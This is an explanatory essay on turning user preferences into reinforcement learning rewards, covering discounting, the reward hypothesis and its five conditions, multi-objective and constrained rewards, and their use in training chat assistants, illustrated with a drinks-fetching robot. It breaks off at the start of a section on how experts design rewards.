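# Encoding user preferences and goals as reward signals in interactive systems

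## Rewards, users and goals: the background

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a number called the reward. The reward determines which behaviours count as better than others. In chess, it is easy to choose: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. Household robots, recommenders and chat assistants serve people, and their tasks have no built-in score, so somebody has to produce a number that rises when the system does what its user wants and falls when it does not.

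### The loop and its terms

The user is the person whose preferences or goals the system should serve. The agent is the system that observes, acts and learns. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* sets out the standard loop between an agent and its environment. At each step the agent observes the current state and picks an action, and one step later it receives a reward and enters a new state. The environment includes everything the agent cannot change at will. The mechanism that computes the reward must be part of the environment, even if it sits inside the robot's casing, because an agent that could set its own reward would have no task left. The user is part of the environment by the same rule.

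Six terms describe what happens in the loop:

- A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions: π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s.
- A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions: τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …). For a chat assistant it is a response or a conversation.
- A reward is a single number for a step or a response: r(s, a).
- The return is the sum of rewards over a trajectory, with later rewards usually counting for less: G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …
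- The discount factor sets how much less: 0 ≤ γ ≤ 1. At 0 only the next reward counts, and at 1 all rewards count equally.
- Value is the return that the agent can expect from a state onwards under its policy: V(s) = E[G | s, π].

People often confuse reward with value. The same textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction*, uses reward for what is good immediately and value for what is good in the long run, so a state with a low reward can have a high value if higher rewards usually follow it. The environment gives the agent rewards directly, but the agent has to estimate values from experience. This approach rests on the reward hypothesis, the conjecture that any goal amounts to maximising an expected sum of rewards. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out to specify the conditions under which the hypothesis holds.

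### A robot that fetches drinks

Suppose a robot carries drinks from the kitchen to a user on the sofa. The user wants the drink soon, hates spills, and dislikes noise because a child is asleep next door. A designer turns these preferences into reward weights: +10 for a delivered drink, −1 for every time step, −2 for a noisy step and −4 for a spill.

On a hasty trip, the robot picks up the glass (−1), crosses the tiles noisily (−1 − 2 = −3) and hands over the drink, spilling some on the carpet (10 − 1 − 4 = 5). On a careful trip, it takes five quiet steps at −1 each and delivers a full glass on the sixth (10 − 1 = 9).

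| Trip | Rewards, step by step | Return at γ = 1 | Return at γ = 0.9 | Return at γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty | −1, −3, 5 | 1 | 0.35 | −0.65 |
| Careful | −1, −1, −1, −1, −1, 9 | 4 | 1.22 | −1.26 |

The careful trip has the higher discounted return at the two higher discount factors but not at 0.7, where the large reward at the end of the six-step trip shrinks to about a sixth of its size. The user's wishes are the same in every column, so whether the carpet gets wet depends here on the discount factor, which an engineer usually sets.

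Suppose the hasty robot spills half the time. Just before it hands over the glass, its latest reward is −3, but the value of its position is ½ × 5 + ½ × 9 = 7.

If the designer forgot about spills, the hasty trip would score −1 − 3 + 9 = 5 without discounting, the careful one would still score 4, and the robot would learn to hurry. Researchers call the reward an agent trains on a proxy reward, since it may differ from what the user wants. The version with all four weights is also a proxy, because this user might mind red wine on the carpet far more than water, and noise only after the child's bedtime.

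### What the user wants, and what comes out at the other end

People who discuss "the user's reward" tend to conflate four things: what the user wants, what the user says or does, the reward someone infers from it, and the behaviour the agent learns. Information can be lost between each of these and the next.

Users may not fully know what they want. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives users' merely implicit understanding of the task as one reason why reward functions are hard to design. For example, someone may realize that noise matters to them only when the robot makes noise near the nursery.

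User feedback is also an uneven record of what people want. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe an early example, a software agent in the text-based online community LambdaMOO that they trained on live rewards and punishments from users. Cobot could, for example, introduce two people to each other or propose a topic of conversation. From May to October 2000, it took 63,123 such actions and received 3,171 reward and punishment events from 254 users, or about one for every twenty actions. The average reward fell over those months. Isbell and colleagues did not attribute this to growing dissatisfaction, because satisfied users tended to stop giving feedback, while others got used to Cobot or bored with it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal found that untrained people teaching a simulated robot used rewards to guide what it would do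 next as well as to judge what it had done. Someone who praises a robot as it turns towards the fridge may mean "yes, go there", and an algorithm that treats the praise as a judgement of the turn would misinterpret it.

Somebody then has to convert the signal into a number. *WildReward* (2026) does this with the messages that people send after a chatbot's reply, and its labelling instructions show how much judgement the conversion takes. A message such as "Okay, next question." carries no clear attitude and gets the neutral grade, but the labeller may raise the grade if the chatbot's reply was good or lower it if the reply was poor. This is a sensible way to fill a gap in the data, though an adjusted grade records the labeller's opinion of the reply, not anything the user expressed.

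The last join lies between the reward and the behaviour. Leike and colleagues keep two questions apart here, whether the reward matches the user's intentions and whether the policy matches the reward, since training can fall short of a perfectly good reward. *RDA* (2026), which concerns the automatic design of rewards, puts the pieces into one line:

R* ∈ arg max S(L(E, R), I), taken over the possible rewards R.

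The learning algorithm L takes an environment E and a reward R and returns a policy. The score S compares the policy's behaviour with an instruction I. On this definition, the quality of a reward depends on the behaviour that training on it produces. Because the score uses only the instruction to represent what the user wants, it misses anything the user wanted but left out of the instruction.

*ROOT* (2026) defines the gap as Δ = E[d(τ, T)], the average discrepancy d between the agent's trajectories τ and the behaviour that the user intended for task T. Nobody can compute d, because it exists only as the user's implicit criterion. While searching for a better proxy reward, *ROOT* therefore uses an AI model as a proxy for the user's judgement. The model watches video of the agent's attempts and points out discrepancies.

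### Learning objective and task objective

*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) distinguishes the learning objective from the task objective. The learning objective is what the agent maximises, such as the expected sum of future rewards from a human trainer. The task objective is what the trainer has in mind and ultimately uses to judge the agent, and the agent does not know it. An agent can do very well on the learning objective and very badly on the task objective, and Knox and Stone were able to produce this effect at will.

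Knox and Stone used mountain car, a standard exercise in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They modeled each person's rewards from the logs of an earlier study, in which 19 people had taught agents this task with live reward. They then trained new agents on these 19 fixed models with discount factors from 0 to 1. At a discount factor of 1, performance was the worst possible with all 19 models, as the car never reached the top within the time limit. Yet with every model, the agent collected more predicted human reward per attempt at 1 than at 0.

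People give more praise than criticism. If a loop of actions earns a little net praise each time, an agent that adds up all future reward maximizes its return by repeating the loop forever, because reaching the goal ends the attempt and the praise. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. It can also arise with a discount factor below 1. Suppose the drinks robot's user gives encouragement worth 0.5 per step. At γ = 0.99, circling the coffee table forever has a return of 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50, compared with at most 10 for handing over the drink.

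Knox and Stone note that the 19 people in the mountain-car experiment had been teaching agents with a discount factor of 0, and might have rewarded a more far-sighted learner differently. So in a second experiment, people taught an agent that already used the discount factor being tested to cross a small grid to a goal. Performance again fell as the discount factor rose, and 35 of the 42 resulting reward models contained at least one positive circuit. Some trainers did adapt, and at the highest discount factors most gave more punishment than reward, but this was mostly not enough to prevent positive circuits. Both tasks are small and end at a goal, which is where loops do the most harm, so the results are weak evidence of how often a kitchen robot or a chatbot would fail in this way. The cause is more general, though, since trainers used praise to comment on a single step and the algorithm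 treated it as reward to accumulate.

### Who supplies the reward, and why use one

A designer can write the reward by hand. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a simulated walker rewarded for staying up and moving forward and penalised for effort. Users can also supply the reward live, as Cobot's users did. Another option is a reward model, a function fitted to human judgements that predicts the reward a person would give. *WildReward* fits a reward model to records of use instead. The survey also describes rewards generated by AI models, which replace human judges.

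Rewards are an indirect way to get a robot to fetch a drink. The user could instead give it instructions or demonstrate the task. Isbell and colleagues considered writing rules by hand for when each of Cobot's actions was appropriate, but expected such rules to be inaccurate and soon out of date. Demonstrations require someone who can do the task, and few people could steer a robot arm through a kitchen, although anyone can see that the glass arrived half empty. Leike and colleagues argue that an agent that follows its user's demonstrations will typically not end up much better than the user, whereas an agent that learns from judgements of outcomes can find methods the user would never have thought of.

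That argument assumes, as Leike and colleagues acknowledge, that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. But they note that checking the answer to a yes-or-no question can be as hard as finding it, unless the agent also has to explain itself. Knox and Stone add some practical advantages. Giving reward takes no programming, the same two keys work for any task, and the trainer sees what the agent has learned while still teaching it. They also speculate that giving reward demands less skill and concentration than giving demonstrations.

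### From live reward to chat assistants

Cobot learned directly from its users' rewards. TAMER, introduced later in the 2000s, fits a model to a trainer's live feedback and acts on the model's predictions. Knox, Stone and Breazeal then used TAMER on a physical robot. *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* reports the first successful teaching of a robot purely by free-form human reward. They got different behaviours from the same robot by changing only the reward and how the trainer interacted with it.

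*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the history from there to language models. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues asked people to choose between clips of an agent playing Atari games and fitted a reward model to the choices. From 2019 researchers applied the same idea to text. OpenAI's method for training InstructGPT became the template. OpenAI tuned a language model on example answers, fitted a reward model to people's comparisons of its responses (33,000 prompts), then trained the language model against that reward model (another 31,000 prompts). OpenAI named the same methods when it announced ChatGPT. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann and Weng, 2023) defines the approach by its use of human feedback in place of an engineered reward function.

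The reinforcement learning loop is different for chat assistants. In the standard set-up, as Lambert describes it, one action is a whole response y to a prompt x, and the reward model scores it once. The next prompt comes from a dataset and does not depend on the response. There is usually no discounting, and the objective reduces to maximising E[r(x, y)]. This objective does not account for what happens to the user after the response, unless the person who judged the response considered it.

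Since late 2024, developers have added a lot of training on verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs the code. Lambert now treats learning from preferences as one of several training stages, concerned largely with style and hard-to-quantify preferences. A program cannot check whether a user found an explanation patronising, so developers still need a reward that comes directly or indirectly from people for such judgements.

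The work has the same natural order for a chatbot as for the drinks robot. Designers first need to know whether a single number can represent the user's goal at all, before they argue about weights. If it can, they can try to write the reward down and check it for loopholes. Where that fails, they have to get the reward from people, using praise and criticism given while the agent acts, comparisons of finished attempts, or records of ordinary use. Interpreting any of these requires some theory of what a person's choices reveal. The agent then trains hard on the resulting reward, and errors too small to notice in the reward can become large in its behaviour. There may also be two people on the sofa who disagree about the noise, or one who hasn't decided.

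## Testing whether a goal fits in one number

Richard Sutton meant his reward hypothesis to cover "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". If he is right, every goal fits in one number and a designer can go straight to choosing weights. Bowling and colleagues showed that the hypothesis holds exactly when preferences meet five conditions. A designer can turn each condition into a question for the user before writing any reward.

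### Five conditions and five questions

Bowling and colleagues assume that a goal ranks lotteries over trajectories, where a lottery gives each possible trajectory a probability. The ranking doesn't depend on the environment. A quiet evening with a late drink keeps its place in the user's ranking even if narrow doors and creaky floorboards prevent the drinks robot from providing one.

Write A ≽ B when the user likes lottery A at least as much as lottery B, and pA + (1 − p)C for a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The conditions are:

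- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. A user may be indifferent between tea and coffee, but may not lack a view. "For any two evenings I describe, can you say which you'd prefer, or that you don't mind?"
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea has no best drink for the robot to bring. "You like tea more than coffee and coffee more than juice. Do you like tea more than juice?"
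- Independence: A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any p strictly between 0 and 1. If the kettle may be broken and the user may get water anyway, that should not change which hot drink they ask for. "Would you still choose tea over coffee if there were some chance of getting water instead?"
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then some probability p makes pA + (1 − p)C exactly as good as B. Let A be a drink now, B a drink in ten minutes and C broken glass near the child. "Is there a risk of broken glass so small that you'd accept it to get your drink sooner?"
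- Temporal indifference: putting the same step t in front of both A and B multiplies the strength of the user's preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. The preference for tea over coffee may fade when both are an hour away, but it may not reverse because of something the robot did first. "Does what you want next depend on what the robot has already done?"

Temporal indifference is the hardest to picture. Suppose γ(t) = 1 and a coin toss decides whether a user gets tea or coffee. One of the drinks will come a minute late if the coin picks it. Temporal indifference requires that the user not care which drink has the delay, even if they much prefer tea. With γ(t) below 1, a user who prefers tea would rather the coffee be the late one.

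The theorem is that a user's preferences meet all five conditions if and only if there is a Markov reward r, which depends only on the latest step, and a discount γ such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where t is a step, h is the rest of the trajectory, and the user always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. The reward is unique apart from its scale. Bowling and colleagues have also published a formalisation of the theorem in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs.

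The discount in this theorem may differ from step to step, and the user's preferences determine it. On this account, the engineer should not have freely chosen the discount factor for the hasty and careful trips, because how much the user minds waiting is part of the goal.

The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and they are enough to guarantee a utility u for whole trajectories. They also guarantee a kind of reward, because the designer can set the reward for each step to the change in utility, u(h·t) − u(h), where h now stands for everything that happened before that step. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole trajectory. But the reward for a step may depend on everything since the robot was switched on, and the agent may have no record of that. For the reward to depend only on the latest step, the designer also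 needs temporal indifference.

Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that recovers the reward and the discount from a user's answers. It sorts short trajectories by preference, then searches, for each one, for the probability at which the user is indifferent between that trajectory and a gamble on the best and worst ones. For a robot with 20 possible observations and 5 actions, the sorting alone could take more than a thousand comparisons, which few users would finish. The five questions above take much less effort, but a few answers that show no violation cannot prove that none exists.

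### Goals that memory repairs

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who must convey a task through reward to a learning agent, Bob. Alice may think of her task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. For each of these three forms, Abel and colleagues found tasks that no Markov reward can convey. In one, Bob must choose opposite actions in two places.

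Suppose the drinks robot passes through the hall and then the landing every night, and the user wants it to leave exactly one lamp on. The robot observes only which room it is in. After any discounting, leaving the hall lamp on earns a reward of a and leaving it off earns b, while the same choices on the landing earn c and d. The two acceptable policies earn a + d and b + c. The unacceptable ones, which leave both lamps on or both off, earn a + c and b + d. Each pair adds up to a + b + c + d, so no choice of values can make both acceptable policies earn more than both unacceptable ones.

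This goal violates temporal indifference. After lighting the hall, the robot should leave the landing dark, and after leaving the hall dark, it should light the landing. A factor γ(t) can shrink a preference to nothing but cannot reverse it. One bit of memory solves the problem. If the state includes whether the hall lamp is on, the designer can give 1 point on the landing if exactly one lamp is lit at the end. In another of Abel and colleagues' examples, an agent may move in any direction across a grid as long as it never changes direction. That goal needs only a record of the first move.

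Abel and colleagues also give an efficient test for whether a reward exists for a task. It compares each acceptable policy with policies that differ from it in a single action. For each policy, it computes how often the agent will visit each state, giving later visits less weight. The return is then a linear function of the unknown rewards, and linear programming either finds rewards that rank the acceptable policies above the rest or shows that none exist. They ran the test on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and this became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. Users do not pick their goals at random, so these results are poor evidence of how often a real goal would fail, but they do show that the lamp example is not an isolated case. The test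 also requires a complete model of the environment, and a task may have a suitable reward in each of two houses but no single reward that works in both.

Caution can depend on the past in the same way. Suppose a host's satisfaction is the square root of the number of glasses served. The robot can carry one glass safely or a tray of three, which it drops half the time. Before it has served anyone, the single glass gives a satisfaction of 1 and the tray an average of ½ × √3 ≈ 0.87. After nine glasses, the single glass gives √10 ≈ 3.16 and the tray ½ × 3 + ½ × √12 ≈ 3.23. The host therefore wants the robot to carry a single glass early in the party and the tray later, but a reward of one point per glass served would make it choose the tray all evening.

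This host's preferences meet the first four conditions but violate temporal indifference. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved a general result about such goals in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all trajectories in the same order, then one return is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. A designer therefore cannot adjust the reward to turn the return into its square root, its logarithm or another usual formula for risk aversion. Skalse and Abate note an exception for environments that branch like a tree, where the robot never returns to the same state, so each state already reveals the past.

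The repair is again memory. If the state includes the number of glasses served, the designer can pay √(new total) − √(old total), which is 1 for the first glass and about 0.16 for the tenth. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) does this for a large class of risk-sensitive goals by adding a running total of past reward, called the stock, to the state. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) gives the update rule with discounting:

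Cₜ₊₁ = (Cₜ + Rₜ₊₁) / γ.

Dividing by γ converts past rewards to the scale of the current step, so the agent can add them to future rewards.

### Three routes that no weighting can rank

Many goals have several parts, and the obvious way to combine them is a weighted sum. Suppose the robot can take three routes from the kitchen, and the user scores each one from 0 to 10 for safety and for speed. Let w be the weight on safety and 1 − w the weight on speed.

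| Route | Safety | Speed | Sum at w = 0.3 | Sum at w = 0.5 | Sum at w = 0.7 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Middle | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Fast | 0 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The middle route scores 4 at any weighting. One of the two weights is always at least ½, so one of the extreme routes always scores at least 5. A user who wants a trip that is tolerable on both counts will never get it from a weighted sum, whatever value of w the designer chooses.

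None of the three routes is worse than another on both counts, so all three lie on the Pareto front. The middle route lies in a part of the front that curves inwards, and Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* that no linear weighting favours an option there.

Using the smaller of the two scores as the reward still gives a single number, and it works for one trip: the middle route gets 4 and the others get 0. Over an evening of two trips, the designer has to choose between taking the minimum of the evening's totals and taking it after each trip. One careful trip and one fast trip give totals of 10 and 10, while two middle trips give 8 and 8, so the minimum of the totals favors the mixed evening. But if the robot receives the minimum after each trip and adds up the results, the mixed evening earns 0 and the two middle trips earn 8. An agent trained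 on this reward would choose the two middle trips, even though their totals are lower on both scores.

Rewarding the evening's totals correctly requires the state to include a running total for each objective. The robot then receives the increase in the minimum of these totals, which is 0 after the careful trip and 10 after the fast one. This makes the goal fit in one number, but the robot has more states to learn about and gets no reward for the first half of a good plan.

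A robot that flips a coin between the careful and fast routes averages 5 on both counts. The minimum of its averages is therefore 5, which beats the middle route, but the average of its minimums is 0. A user who cares only about long-run averages needs the minimum of the averages, while one who wants every trip to be tolerable needs the average of the minimums. The minimum of the averages violates independence because it scores the careful and fast routes equally, at 0, but mixing each half and half with the fast route changes the scores to 5 and 0.

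### Goals that memory cannot repair

Now suppose the user wants the fastest service, provided that safety averages at least 4. The middle and careful routes meet this requirement, with speeds of 4 and 0, but the fast route does not. The user therefore prefers the middle route to the careful one, and the careful route to the fast one.

The middle and fast routes can each be mixed half and half with the careful one. The mixture of middle and careful averages 7 for safety and 2 for speed, and the mixture of fast and careful averages 5 for both. Both mixtures meet the safety minimum, so the user now prefers the one with the fast route because it is quicker. This reversal violates independence. Continuity also fails, because it requires some mixture of the middle and fast routes to be exactly as good as the careful one. Any chance of the fast route pulls average safety below 4 and makes the mixture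 worse than careful, and with no chance of it the user has the middle route, which is better than careful. Bowling and colleagues found both failures in constrained goals of this type.

A better memory would not help the robot, because the safety floor applies to an average over everything that might have happened, which no record of a single trip contains. The best policy under this floor is to take the careful route 40% of the time and the fast route 60%, for an average safety of exactly 4 and an average speed of 6. Many users would strongly object to a robot that offsets reckless trips with very slow ones.

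Such a user probably meant the floor to hold on every trip. If they would accept a finite penalty for a breach, however large, the goal meets the first four conditions, and the only memory it needs is a running safety score in the state. If no benefit could justify even the slightest risk of a breach, the goal still violates continuity. Asking the user which they mean would help, since "keep it safe" could mean any of these.

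Some risk-averse goals have the same problem as the average floor. Suppose a host scores a lottery by its mean number of glasses minus the variance. A guaranteed zero glasses scores 0, and so does an even chance of zero or two glasses, which has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. Now suppose a coin flip replaces each option with two guaranteed glasses half the time. The first option becomes an even chance of zero or two glasses, which still scores 0. The second becomes a three-quarters chance of two glasses and a one-quarter chance of zero, which scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. The host was indifferent between the original options but prefers the second after the change, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a variance penalty as their example of a risk-averse goal, attribute the problem to temporal indifference, and add memory to overcome it. In their example, memory allows a reward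 to make the right policy optimal, but even with memory, the reward cannot rank every policy as the variance penalty does.

Skalse and Abate identify another class of goals, which concern what the agent could do. For example, a user may want the robot never to enter a position from which it could not return to its charger, even if it never needs to return. If the designer knows the house completely, an ordinary reward can penalise every such position. But no single reward does this in every house, and a designer who has to list the dead ends in advance must work out much of what the robot was supposed to learn.

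### The dispute over scalar reward

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) make the best-known case for a single number. Their main hypothesis, about intelligence, proposes that abilities such as perception, language and social skill arise in an agent that maximises reward in a rich enough environment. They distinguish this from their co-author Sutton's claim about goals. But they also argue that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, risk-averse utilities and human feedback, including goals of the "I'll know it when I see it" kind.

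Examples from Silver and colleagues suggest that people see separate objectives where there is only one. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games from wins and losses alone, learned to play safe when it was ahead in Go, without a separate reward for caution. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness might learn to persuade young children to make less mess. Silver and colleagues also think that multi-objective and risk-sensitive methods solve special cases and do not usually generalise, whereas a method for maximising cumulative reward would cover those cases too.

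Vamplew and colleagues reverse this last argument. A scalar is a vector with one entry, so the single-reward agent handles the special case. They also argue that a strict ordering of priorities has no scalar equivalent, and that people and animals have many separate drives, such as pain, which calls for an immediate response, and hunger, which can wait for hours. The biological evidence seems the weakest part of their case, since a brain might well keep separate signals for a goal that one number could represent.

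Their point about changing goals is much stronger. If the drinks robot receives only a total reward of −3 for a noisy step, it cannot work out how much of that was due to noise. When the child moves out and noise stops mattering, it has to learn its job again from new rewards. A robot that kept separate estimates for time, noise and spills could drop the noise estimate and recompute its plan almost at once. The point holds even for a goal that meets all five conditions.

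Skalse and Abate give the most precise argument against scalar reward. They consider rules that rank policies by their expected returns on several rewards. If a single Markov reward, with the same states and discount factor, ranks all policies the same way as such a rule, then it can be written as a weighted sum of the original rewards. Rules that put strict priorities on the rewards, require a minimum return on one of them, or rank policies by their lowest expected return therefore have no scalar equivalent except in degenerate cases, such as when the same reward has the lowest expected return under every policy. The result resembles the economist John Harsanyi's theorem that, under certain conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

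Skalse and Abate concede that if a task is defined only by one fixed policy, with no randomness or memory, some Markov reward always makes that policy optimal. The designer could give the middle route 1 point and the other two 0. They require the reward to match the whole ranking because training seldom finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward has to distinguish better failures from worse ones. A robot that has not yet mastered the middle route could not learn from this reward whether crawling or racing was worse.

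Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides let the reward depend on different things. Silver and colleagues define the environment, which emits the reward, as a function of the entire history, so their reward can include a running total and handle the host's square root. Skalse and Abate hold the states fixed, so theirs cannot. Both are right about the case they consider. But even a reward that depends on the entire history cannot express goals that set limits on averages or rank them by priority. A defender of scalar reward can reply that such goals break conditions many people consider rational, and the robot that alternates between crawling and racing gives this reply some support. But a manager who has to keep average accidents below a legal limit has such a goal, whether or not it meets those conditions.

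### Who sets the trade-off

If a goal does not fit in one number, the designer can keep the objectives apart as a vector of rewards. One approach is to learn several policies that cover the Pareto front and let the user choose among them. The user then sets the trade-off after seeing what each policy does, which is easier than naming weights in advance. Another is to pick a formula U that scores the expected returns J₁, …, Jₖ together. Skalse and Abate suggest training directly on such a formula if it is smooth, by following its gradient:

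∇U = (∂U/∂J₁)∇J₁ + … + (∂U/∂Jₖ)∇Jₖ.

Each update is a weighted sum, but the weights change during training. With a smoothed version of the minimum, most of the weight goes to whichever objective currently has the lowest score. Here, the person who chooses U sets the trade-off.

With a constraint, a person sets a minimum level of safety and the algorithm finds how heavily to weight safety against speed. The standard method trains the agent on speed + λ × safety, raising the multiplier λ when average safety is below the minimum and lowering it when average safety is above. Users may find a minimum easier to supply than a weight. They might ask for "no more than one spill a month", but few could say how many seconds of delay they would accept to avoid a spill.

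The three routes also illustrate a weakness of the method. At λ = 1, the careful and fast routes both score 10 and the middle one scores 8. At any lower λ the agent always takes the fast route, and at any higher λ it always takes the careful one. The right answer is a 40–60 mixture of the two, but at λ = 1 the agent is indifferent between this and every other mixture of them, including those that violate the floor. In practice, λ can oscillate around 1, making the agent switch between the two routes.

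A designer can express strict priorities with just an ordered list of objectives. The agent first finds the policies that do best on the top objective, then chooses among these by the next one. If safety comes first, the robot takes the careful route, and speed matters only between equally safe routes. Exact ties are rare when an agent has to estimate its returns, so speed might never matter. Designers can count policies as tied if their safety returns are close enough, but the threshold they choose determines how much safety the agent can give up for speed.

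### Separate objectives in language models

Chat assistants have the same conflict between being useful and being safe. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, a position paper, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) object that in a weighted sum, a high score on one dimension can hide a serious violation on another. They call for vector rewards, with hard priorities where the stakes are high. They wrote 91 prompts involving conflicting values, disagreement or missing information, and judged that only 13.7% of the responses from four current models handled the difficulty properly. The test did not compare training methods, so it cannot show that scalar rewards caused the failures.

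Several recent methods use constraints. They build on Safe RLHF, which has one model that scores a response's helpfulness, r(x, y), and another that scores its harm, c(x, y). *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) reduces the problem to finding one multiplier. For a given λ, the best policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y)) / β),

where π_ref is the model before this adjustment and β sets how strongly the method resists moving away from it. Because of this resistance, the policy shifts smoothly as λ changes and does not jump between extremes as the robot did. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) handles many objectives at once. It adds up the soft ones with weights that somebody fixes in advance and the hard ones with multipliers that the algorithm learns.

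*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises learned multipliers because their guarantees apply only to an average over training, and nobody can average a large model's parameters in the way required. It replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when expected harm exceeds the limit. This limit, too, applies to the average response, because limiting the harm of every possible response would make training brittle. A chatbot can therefore stay within the limit, as the robot did, if many harmless answers offset a few harmful ones.

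Somebody still has to choose the limit. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tests its method on a small language model, calls the limit a "user-specified safety threshold". Here, "user" means whoever runs the training. The person who later chats with the model has no say in the limit and will probably never learn what it was.

Other work keeps the rewards separate for only part of the calculation. Developers often train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several responses to the same prompt. The training signal for each response is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding several rewards together first can produce the same signals from different scores. Suppose a response can earn one point for correctness and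 one for format. If two responses have totals of 0 and 1, their signals are −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the signals are the same, although the better response now has both points. The GDPO method standardises each reward separately before adding, which gives −1.41 and +1.41 in the second case. *BalCapRL* (2026), on image captioning, proves more generally that summing first makes different trade-offs with equal sums indistinguishable.

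Liu and colleagues also tested whether changing the weights in a combined reward has the effect designers expect. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small reasoning model, to solve mathematics problems correctly and in at most 4,000 tokens. Keeping answers short is much easier than getting them right, and the model learned it first. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on AIME, a mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) also describes how training on a combined reward tends to favour whichever part is easiest to improve.

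Rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct worked better. If the points for correctness and brevity are simply added, a short wrong answer scores 1, the same as a long correct one. With the condition, a wrong answer scores 0, a long correct answer 1 and a short correct answer 2.

| Training | Correct on AIME | Over-long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Plain length reward, GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
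| Plain length reward, GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Conditional length reward, GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Conditional length reward, GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only GDPO combined with the conditional reward made the model more accurate than it had been at the start. Song warns that keeping objectives separate tends to make training slower and less stable, but GDPO was the more stable method in these experiments. This may be partly because GDPO separates the rewards only briefly and still ends with one number for each response. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and divides each reward among the tokens of a response. The model replays its answer with and without the information that a checker uses, and the tokens whose probabilities change most receive most of that checker's reward.

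The conditional reward is also a single number computed nonlinearly, like the minimum for the three routes. It needs no running totals because this kind of training treats a whole response as one step. If a developer wanted a tutor to be correct and brief over a whole conversation, the reward for the tenth answer would depend on the previous nine, and the model would need to keep track of them.

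## Writing the reward down and checking it

A designer whose goal can be expressed as one number can try to write a formula for it by hand. The designer usually chooses features, which are measurable quantities such as time, noise and spills, and gives each one a weight. The designer then predicts which behaviour would score best, trains the agent, compares the agent's behaviour with the user's judgement, and revises the formula. The prediction takes only pencil and paper, and it can reveal mistakes that the designer would otherwise find only after training.

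The drinks robot's original weights include +10 for a delivery and −1 for each step. If the user moves to the garden, fourteen quiet steps from the kitchen, a delivery there scores 10 − 14 = −4. If the robot can instead end the task by returning to its charger in one step, it scores −1, so a robot trained on these weights would learn to ignore anyone in the garden. Raising the delivery reward to 30 fixes this, but it also increases the reward for bringing drinks that nobody ordered. The designer therefore also has to change the delivery feature so that it counts only ordered drinks.

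It also helps to predict how much risk a reward would lead an agent to take. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. If p is the chance of a crash, driving has a higher expected reward than parking whenever 10(1 − p) − 50p > 0, which holds for any p below one in six. A car that maximizes this reward would therefore drive even if it crashed on one trip in seven, a risk few passengers would accept. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) develops eight sanity checks for common errors in written rewards and applies them to published research on driving.

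### How thirty experts did it

Most designers design rewards by trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way. They then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, design a reward in a one-hour session.

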